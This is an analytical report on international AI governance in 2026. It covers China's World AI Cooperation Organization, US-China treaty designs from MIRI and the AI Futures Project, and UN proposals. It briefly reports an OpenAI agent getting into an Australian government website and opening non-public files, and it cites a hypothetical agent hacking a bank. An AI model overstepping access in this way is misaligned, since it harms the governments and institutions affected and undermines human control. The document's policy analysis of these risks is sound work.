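### The World AI Cooperation Organization

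Twenty-nine states signed the agreement to create WAICO on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the next day Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. His attendance helped China present the new body as a complement to the UN rather than a rival.

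Ten of the first 29 countries to sign up to the World AI Cooperation Organization are African and twelve are Asian, including China. The others are Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela, according to the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. India, South Korea and the members of the G7 and EU did not sign. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

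This membership overlaps heavily with the countries that American chip rules single out. Belarus, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Myanmar, Nicaragua and Russia are under American arms embargoes, and Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the five countries added in November. So at least ten of the original signatories have a direct reason to like an organisation that promises fairer access. But apart from China, none of the 29 appears in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, so a WAICO rule on frontier models would, for now, apply almost entirely to Chinese companies.

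The agreement is mostly about cooperation. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through it article by article:

| Matter | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Functions | Matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning strategies and technical standards, supporting open-source AI, promoting global governance in step with the UN |
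| Organs | A Council of all members, which decides, and a Secretariat |
| Decisions | Consensus; if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting |
| Quorum | Two thirds of all members |
| Money | Members' dues, scaled to their means; donations, including from companies, if the Council approves; income from projects |
| Joining and leaving | Open to all states, with Council approval; one year's notice to withdraw |
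| Start | After three ratifications |

The voting rules, as Magliveras describes them, give China no veto. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend a meeting and 18 could carry a vote, which is fewer than half the members. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with the original 29 members, but two thirds of the 20 who must attend is 14.) China's influence would more likely come from hosting the organisation, supplying much of its training and technology, and perhaps paying for it. Magliveras worries that the organisation could start with only three members, because any two could then decide for the whole organisation.

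WAICO is not running yet. By 10 November 2026 it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Two more approvals would bring the agreement into force. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance in August.

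### Would China's proposals restrain anyone?

None of WAICO's current functions involves inspecting laboratories, approving models before release or capping the compute used in training, and military AI is outside its scope. Magliveras thinks the organisation could later produce binding principles without a new treaty, and that these might then shape the UN's work. This is formally possible, but the principles would need enough votes in the Council, and many members will have joined to get AI rather than to restrict it.

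In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak institute CEIAS, three analysts see different purposes in the organization (WAICO). Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks it mostly repackages AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She argues that it could give China a standing group of supporters at the UN and a channel for selling Chinese AI, which would spread Chinese norms along with the infrastructure. Michael Caster, of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, believes the aim is to make state control of information look normal, though he calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, thinks China wants open-weight models to become the global default, which would erode the prices American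 companies can charge, even if Chinese companies earn little from it.

García Herrero's account suggests a test of Chinese sincerity. If a dangerous capability appears in an open-weight model, the obvious precaution is to stop publishing models that have it. A rule requiring this would restrict the product that is winning China users in developing countries. If the Chinese government accepted the rule anyway, it would show that it cares about more than market share.

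There is some evidence of genuine concern in China about AI safety. Charlie Andrade notes in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) that between January and June 2025 China matched its total output of national AI safety standards for the three years before, and that its leading laboratories have signed a voluntary safety pledge. Domestic safety standards do nothing for China's image in Africa, so they are better evidence of concern than speeches. Chinese and Western scientists also jointly named red lines that AI should not cross, including autonomous self-replication, at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

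It is unclear how far the scientists' views reflect the government's. Li points out that Chinese AI institutes work closer to the state than Western ones. This gives them more influence at home, but it makes it hard for foreigners to tell independent analysis from official messaging. CISS noted that China had also published no clear objectives for the bilateral dialogue. If the government were eager for limits on frontier AI, it would probably have proposed some there, since the United States was the only other country able to adopt matching limits.

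China is probably sincere about wanting access and a say, since it has pursued both consistently since 2023 and gains from both. Its interest in restraint is harder to judge, because it has not yet proposed anything that would require it to give something up.

### Would Washington limit its own companies?

The US government already restrains American technology companies when it believes national security requires it. By the end of Nvidia's 2026 financial year, chip controls had effectively shut the company out of China's large market for data-centre computing power, and it complained that its absence had helped competitors build up their own customers and developers, InfoCom reported. Blablová writes that Washington for a time required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models and introduced reviews of frontier models before release. She cites these shifts as reasons why other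 countries might find China the steadier partner. They are also evidence that the administration will restrain an American laboratory if it sees a threat.

The US government has not accepted limits set by others. According to Andrade, the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on conditions for military use. Since the government would not accept such conditions from an American supplier, it is unlikely to accept them from a UN committee.

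The American objection could be one of principle or of convenience, and the difference affects how easily the position might change. The administration has behaved the same way in every forum, including at a Paris summit that China did not run, which suggests principle. But the Action Plan links governance bodies directly to the contest with China, which suggests convenience. That explanation also fits McGuire's view that limits are unattractive to the United States because it is ahead. If he is right, the position could change quickly if China caught up, or if an American model caused a disaster that the government could not blame on anyone else. If the objection is one of principle, even those events might produce only tougher American law.

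A formal treaty that binds American laboratories looks unlikely under this administration, but matching domestic rules look more plausible. Each government could adopt a similar test for dangerous models under its own law and tell the other what it had done. Trump could then truthfully say that no foreign government had regulated American AI.

### Where the positions meet

| Subject | United States | China |
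|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Wants a bilateral channel | Wants a bilateral channel |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Wants to keep AI models from non-state actors | Wants governments to share information about threats |
| Human control | Bessent: people must take part in military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
| Chips | Tightened controls in November 2026 | Opposes broad national-security restrictions |
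| Pace | Rejects anything that would "stifle" AI | Wants faster and wider spread |
| Inspection | Auditors for the companies, under a voluntary accord | No inspectors in WAICO |
| Main forum | Direct talks | The UN and WAICO, alongside direct talks |

The first three rows of the table are the realistic agenda for the bilateral dialogue. The two governments also nearly agree on pace, in that both refuse to slow down. People who want a treaty to limit frontier models would have to change both governments' minds.

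Even shared concerns are hard to turn into rules. One example is the risk that a terrorist group uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon. An American laboratory that keeps its model on its own servers can reduce this risk by screening customers, blocking dangerous requests and protecting the model from theft. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its model's parameters can do none of this after release, so it would have to withhold the model to achieve the same goal. A rule against giving dangerous models to non-state actors would therefore sound neutral but require much more of China. Chinese negotiators, who want chips most of all, might reasonably ask for something in return.

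Inspection raises a similar problem. The November rule requires suppliers to keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power in data centres around the world. Some of those records would help verify an agreement on frontier training. But their purpose is to enforce American controls against China, and the rule would not let China see the equivalent records for American companies.

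## The case for a US-China deal first

Most people who want to start with a US-China deal accept that neither government would sign one today. They are writing terms that governments could adopt after a disaster or near miss changes their minds. Two groups have published detailed designs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a small team of forecasters around former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026.

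### Why begin with two

Supporters of starting with a US-China deal argue that these two countries are the closest to building a dangerous system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. Supporters want to use that extra time to bring in all the other countries.

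The gap may be shorter than a couple of years, since the French company Mistral seemed to trail by only about eight months in 2025. But Mistral needs chips, like other AI companies, and the US and Chinese governments could make them hard to get if both wanted it to stop.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, some reluctantly. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while states that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and might face sanctions. This prediction therefore depends partly on persuasion and partly on pressure that only the United States and China could apply.

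Supporters also argue that fewer parties can agree faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a deal needs every government's approval and each independently has an 80% chance of accepting. A deal between two governments would then have a 64% chance of acceptance (0.8 × 0.8), and a deal among ten would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

The calculation treats each decision as independent, like separate coin tosses. Real governments react to the same events and to each other. If one frightening accident would persuade all ten, and such an accident has an 80% chance of happening, then ten governments are as likely to agree as two. Treaties also seldom need every party. China's World AI Cooperation Organization needs only three ratifications to start. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

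| What the deal needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Both of two governments | 64% |
| All of ten | 11% |
| Any seven of ten | 88% |
| The United States, China and any five of eight others | 60% |
| All of ten, if the other eight are each 98% likely to accept once the two have agreed | 54% |

Adding eight countries barely lowers the odds of a deal if the deal can survive three of them refusing. The odds fall with the number of governments that can each block the deal, which is two in either case. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to give few states a veto, but a much weaker reason to keep the others out of the negotiations. Including them might even change the 80%, since China prefers UN forums and the United States dislikes them.

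Scher and colleagues make a better argument for keeping the number of parties small, which is that the limit on training compute would need frequent updates after the deal is signed. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, an unchanged limit would permit models as capable as those that needed 27 times as much computing when it was set. If a hundred governments had to approve each change, the limit would always be out of date.

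### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, about a third of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and restrict research that might help developers get around the ban. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council sets policy, approves the budget, which only its members fund, and appoints the head of a technical body that does the daily work. It acts by consensus, except that any member can veto a decision of the technical body. The head of that body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

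Other states can join the agreement without getting a seat on the Council. The draft leaves the choice of Council members to negotiation, and Scher and colleagues suggest states with great power or particular leverage over AI. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Ordinary members may attend Council debates by invitation, and they meet every three years to review the agreement. They may also propose amendments, but the Council can ignore them. An amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree on it, even if other members object. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so the draft suggests a separate arrangement like the one that already lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants.

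These rules would restrict even modest projects in other countries. A training run that would keep 16 H100 chips busy for more than about a week needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. A well-funded university laboratory owns about that many chips, according to MIRI. A professor in Toronto who wanted to train a modest model would have to wait for both inspectors, and either could refuse.

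Suppose Japan has joined and suspects a Chinese company of secretly training a model above the limit. Japan notifies China and the Council. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy Japan, Japan can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council approves inspections only by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion, so China could block the inspection of its own site. It could probably also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement.

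The United States and China are each restrained mainly by the other. Each uses its own intelligence services to check on the other, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. A complaint from Japan would matter mainly if it convinced Washington.

The draft's enforcement provisions allow any party with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions" against them, whether or not the target has joined. Except in emergencies, parties first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker does not need permission beforehand, but it must publish its aim and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action later,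 but it decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's own vote.

The draft lets a state leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, the state must surrender its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment or make them unusable, and other states may still act against it after it leaves. The coalition could enforce these terms against a small country. Neither Washington nor Beijing would surrender its chips when leaving, and nobody could force either to without risking a war. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to build. They mention stronger ones that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters.

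They also outline one possible route to the treaty in three stages, without recommending it. In the first, the two governments declare that they will not be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. In the second, they set up secure lines between officials, make yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs, while other countries begin to disclose their data centres voluntarily. In the third, the two governments negotiate limits, test ways to verify them and open the agreement to other countries. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing promised in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, although they have not announced any promise about cyberattacks.

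### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story. In it, the American government makes wise choices, while every other actor, including China, behaves as Kokotajlo's team thinks it really would. The team earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice-President Vance has read that scenario, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The team's design is not wholly independent of MIRI's, since Scher and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen for comments on their draft.

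The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing but gives only his own opinions, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Instead the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, which then unfolds in steps:

1. Both countries declare where their chips are and stop training new models.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all chips, old and new, into data centres that the other side can audit.
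3. Developers publish their research methods, though not the trained models themselves.
4. In the early 2030s companies resume training under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same time and at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on making AI safe.
6. Superintelligence follows in 2040, if the safety work has succeeded.

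MIRI would halt AI development for as long as necessary, but Plan A lets it continue because its designers don't expect the deal to last. Alexander points out that arms-control agreements tend to lapse and that either side might hide a few chips and make slow progress with them. Cheating also gets easier every year as hardware and methods improve. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. The AI Futures Project nevertheless treats a longer halt as a serious alternative.

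The plan deters violations through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. China's go to Canada, next to the United States, and America's go to Mongolia, next to China. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. A government considering breaking the deal would therefore expect to lose much of the computing power it needed for the race.

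Other countries join later. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth from AI. He calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Larsen and his co-authors sound more inclusive in their own text, which Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as recommending a deal "between all major world powers", with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

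| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A halt, possibly for decades | A rising ceiling, with superintelligence in 2040 |
| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus | Governments bargaining, chiefly the same two |
| Position of other states | Members without a vote, unless the Council admits them | Observers with some influence |
| What other states receive | Security and permitted uses of AI | Data centres, access to models, a share of the wealth |
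| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Loss of the data centres built abroad |
| Leaving | Twelve months' notice and surrender of chips | The same loss, for both sides |

### A sure share or a gamble

The United States would lose its lead under both designs. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their draft, and Alexander thinks an enforced tie would suit China because China is behind. This leaves open why the United States would accept either design.

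One argument for a deal is that a guaranteed 20% of future power may be worth more to a government than a 20% chance of all of it, even though the two are equal on average. The last 20% adds mostly prestige, but the first 20% lets a country defend itself, feed its people and keep its institutions, and a country left with nothing may not survive.

Suppose a government values a share of power at the square root of that share. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of holding all the power is worth 0.2. The square root of 0.04 is also 0.2, so the government would prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble. By the same reasoning, a rival with an 80% chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 64%. Any deal that gives the weaker side between 4% and 36% therefore leaves both better off than racing.

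The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the value each side places on a share of the outcome rises with the square root of that share. A leader who cares mainly about being first gets little from a shared outcome and would rather gamble. The two sides also have to agree roughly on the odds. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 90% and Beijing puts its own at 50%, they will insist on shares of at least 81% and 25%, which add up to 106%, so no deal can satisfy both.

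Fear of disaster can make the two governments' demands compatible. If both believe that a race has even a 3% chance of ending with nobody in control, their combined demands fall to just under 100%. This result also depends on the assumption that governments value power by its square root. If they valued power in direct proportion to its amount, they would need to believe the risk of disaster was about 29% before their demands could be compatible.

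Some evidence suggests that the two governments would disagree about the odds. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other things an AI economy would need. As a confident rising power, China may not believe that it is about to lose. Kokotajlo conceded in reply that this would weaken China's reason to sign a deal, but added that the United States would have more reason to sign if it were losing its lead.

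Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that terms attractive to one side would repel the other. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which Washington would find hardest to concede. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. He is right that a common danger doesn't settle who gets what. But in the calculation above, some division satisfies both sides once they are frightened enough, so his objection is strongest while the danger still seems remote.

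Nobody has said what 20% of future power would consist of, and a promise of it has to hold after one side has grown stronger. If China accepted 20% in 2029 and the United States could take everything in 2035, the promise would protect China only as far as it could be enforced. Timing also matters, because once one government puts its chance of winning at 99%, it will demand at least 98% in the square-root example, leaving the other at most 2%.

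### When the two disagree

Plan A has no rule for settling disagreements, a flaw raised in the LessWrong critique. The scenario includes an example from 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it because safety tests before release would miss whatever the model learned later. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban that also covers American companies.

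According to the critique, agreements exist to replace this sort of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was supposed to do. On this view, the omission is probably not an accident, because Washington and Beijing would not accept the same tiebreak and neither would let third countries cast the deciding vote. Without a procedure, a government would be placing much of its economy within its rival's reach and hoping that arguing would be enough to settle every dispute.

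Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt something better. He also argued that case-by-case bargaining with open research is a large improvement on the present. That is fair with regard to the open research, but it doesn't address the data centres that each side could destroy. In a nuclear crisis, radar shows whether missiles are in the air. Evidence that someone has begun a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree, so a government could attack the data centres by mistake, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

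MIRI's draft offers a partial remedy. Its technical body would keep a list of approved training methods, and any run large enough to need approval could use only those. If either superpower objected to a new method, the method would stay off the list. Under this rule, the 2031 dispute would have ended in a ban without threats from either side. However, either government could also block a rival's commercial breakthrough and call its objection a safety measure.

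### The charge of duopoly

Abecassis and colleagues warn that a "bipolar structure" is already taking hold in AI, and a treaty written by the two superpowers would give it legal force. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would decide who trains models anywhere, amend the rules for every member, and judge their own use of force. Countries that already depend on American or Chinese systems would also have a legal duty to obey, and would lose their chips if they refused.

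Some critics worry less about other countries being excluded than about the US and China colluding. A commenter on the LessWrong critique argues that every such plan has a similar version in which the governments carrying it out also keep all the power for themselves, and that they would always have reason to choose that version. Privacy is the obvious example. Plan A would run nearly all AI in data centres where inspectors can read what passes through. It protects some private use, but the strictest protection covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without any protection. If Washington and Beijing both dropped the protection, neither would have reason to object to the other doing so.

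Defenders of the two designs reply that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Kokotajlo says his team tried hard to spread power out in Plan A, under which more companies in more countries would have frontier models and the public could see how developers train them. Governments that wanted to spy on users could also do much of that spying already, because most people use models that run on a company's servers.

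These replies are fairly strong against an unrestrained race, but they don't justify denying the other members a vote. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by the need for speed, which is real when a limit must change within days. But that need hardly applies to amending the treaty itself, which could wait some months for approval by, say, two thirds of the members. Under such a rule, the two superpowers could keep their veto but couldn't rewrite everyone else's obligations alone.

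### After the next election

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would probably be the one to sign Plan A's deal that year. Voters could replace that successor in 2032, but the plan needs the deal to last until 2040. Alexander himself notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

Both designs discourage withdrawal by making it harmful to the country that leaves. This would deter a president who weighed the consequences more than one who wanted to be seen tearing up a predecessor's deal. It would also increase the damage if a country left anyway. The LessWrong critique suggests that Beijing might therefore refuse to expose its data centres to an erratic American president. Or China might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and that destroying everyone's chips would leave it ahead. If the deal collapsed after several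 years of published research, many more laboratories would know how to train the strongest models, so a new race would begin with more competitors.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. He reasons that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. A law passed by Congress would also be more likely to survive a change of president than an understanding between two leaders. However, the United States would risk giving away its main concession before China had promised anything, and the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate would leave little time to wait for an answer.

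### Whether mistrust rules it out

Supporters of Plan A say the deal would not require trust, because each side should find the terms worth accepting even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can. According to Alexander, the Plan A team estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that such an effort would have less than a 10% chance of success, which it considers too low to be worth trying.

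A reader on the project's blog objected that slowing the United States might be a goal in itself for China. China could sign, run a secret project that fails, and still come out ahead because the United States had slowed down. The objection is sound, but the secret project adds little to it. A ceiling near the best American models of the day would hold American companies back first, so China would gain even if it followed the rules.

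Better inspections would not remove that gain. American negotiators could reduce it by setting the ceiling at a level Chinese models had already reached, though American companies would then have to withdraw or restrict products they were selling. The negotiators could also ask for something in return, such as an end to the release of the strongest open-weight models. Plan A already includes such a ban, which would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones.

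## The case for a worldwide institution

Under MIRI's draft or Plan A, a country such as Barbados would have to obey rules it had no vote on. Supporters of a worldwide institution want all states to help write the rules from the start, usually through the United Nations. More than thirty governments have asked UN members to explore creating such a body. Those governments have not said how its members would vote, who would pay for it or what it could order anyone to do.

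### Why include everyone

AI can harm countries that have no part in building it. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government website in June and opened public and non-public files (The Business Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). A small country would have even less recourse. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thinks an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacks a Barbadian bank. She also wants a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Barbados could pass such laws, but it would struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets on the island.

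Countries exposed to the risks of AI have a fair claim to a say in the rules, but that doesn't show that giving them a vote would make anyone safer. Supporters of a worldwide institution therefore also argue that governments carry out rules more willingly when they helped write them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. An AI agreement would depend heavily on officials willingly licensing data centres, passing on incident reports and letting evaluators in. Outside pressure can more easily get a government to sign an agreement than to carry it out diligently. But companies and governments also obey rules they had no part in writing when refusing would have serious consequences, as Malaysian data-centre companies do with American chip controls.

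Another argument is that developers can move their work to any state outside the agreement. Stanford HAI put the world's total AI compute in October 2025 at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A single outside state with 1% of that would have 171,000, more than 80 times the roughly 2,000 chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. It could host many training runs of that size, and the engineers could direct them from another country. If all the states that make advanced chips joined, they could refuse to supply outsiders, which would greatly weaken the argument, though they could not take back chips already delivered.

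Poorer countries want access to AI as well as protection from it. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer-security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, quoted these World Bank figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Models also perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a government may learn little from an English safety test about how a model will behave in its clinics. A government that gets only restrictions from an agreement has little reason to enforce them, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization offers such governments training and technology with no limits attached.

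The sums proposed so far are small. Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in first pledges, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that nobody has named any donors. If, for illustration, an H100 and its share of a data centre cost $40,000, the whole fund would buy 75,000 of them, or about 0.4% of the world total in October 2025. The money would be enough to train many officials and do a lot of testing, but not to make any region independent of American or Chinese models.

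### Who has proposed what

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
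2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states signed at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the states were European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Gill. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United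 States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil did not sign at the launch either. The appeal is not binding and defines no thresholds.

The next day, Guterres proposed his own multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework" to the General Assembly, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he repeated the proposal on 23 November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, and asked governments to develop the framework within a year. It would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Gill describes it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. The organisers planned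 no negotiated outcome at Bridgetown and kept military AI off the agenda. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. According to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026), he offered Britain as an "honest broker" because it is close to both the United States and the EU. He also wants AI companies to sign up to rules on transparency and access to their models, which *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded*, an AP report in Mint, calls the harder task. The G20 has the advantage of having both the United States and China as members, but it leaves out most countries, including Barbados, and its leaders' texts need every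 member's consent.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most specific requests. He asked for an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons, shared tests for models, better verification and a way for countries to report serious incidents to each other, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. The day before, an OpenAI executive had told reporters that Altman would urge leaders to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and company safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The industry is divided, however, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose a slowdown.

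| Proposer | Parties | Agenda | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Støre, Stubb and their co-signatories | UN members | An institution for standards, verification and convening | None |
| Guterres | UN members | A framework for testing, transparency and independent oversight | One year from November 2026 |
| Burnham | The G20, with AI companies | One set of principles and standards for frontier AI | During 2027 |
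| Amodei | Governments in general | A ban on AI-made bioweapons, common tests, verification, incident reports | None |

Nobody in the table has proposed a single worldwide negotiation on binding rules with a date for finishing it. Guterres comes closest on who would take part and when, but he isn't asking for a treaty. The Nordic appeal is more ambitious about the institution, but only as something for states to explore. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, made a similar complaint in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), where he welcomed the calls for coordination but thought the urgency required practical solutions.

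Guterres also leaves office at the end of December. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance. The Security Council must recommend a candidate for Secretary-General, and the United States and China can each veto that recommendation. The next Secretary-General will therefore need the approval of both governments before asking either to accept oversight.

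### What exists already

The UN began by seeking expert advice on AI. In 2023 Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body for one year, and in 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The 40-member panel, co-chaired by the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published its first brief on 21 September 2026, on AI safety and the risk that humans lose control of AI. The brief covered the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A second brief in November covered the testing of AI in local languages.

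Governments without their own AI experts can use the panel's findings rather than rely only on the companies' claims. But the panel cannot demand records from a company. Guterres could only encourage experts from frontier laboratories to engage with it, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments exchange views, met for the first time in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. The dialogue lets those countries be heard, but it cannot adopt rules. The next round is due in New York in 2027.

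The Security Council can bind every UN member. It first discussed AI in 2023, and on 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France, which convened the meeting, argued that these risks belong with the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. The Council did not adopt a resolution at the meeting.

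Outside the UN, governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023. At the first, 28 countries backed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The operative verbs in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) are "affirm" and "encourage". Neither the declaration nor any later summit created a legal duty.

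| Summit | Who backed the result | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies in a separate text | Governments would work on shared risk thresholds; companies would publish safety frameworks |
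| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs, including China but not the United States or Britain | Principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation, mainly on spreading AI and its benefits |
| Geneva, 2027 | Still to come | Still to come |

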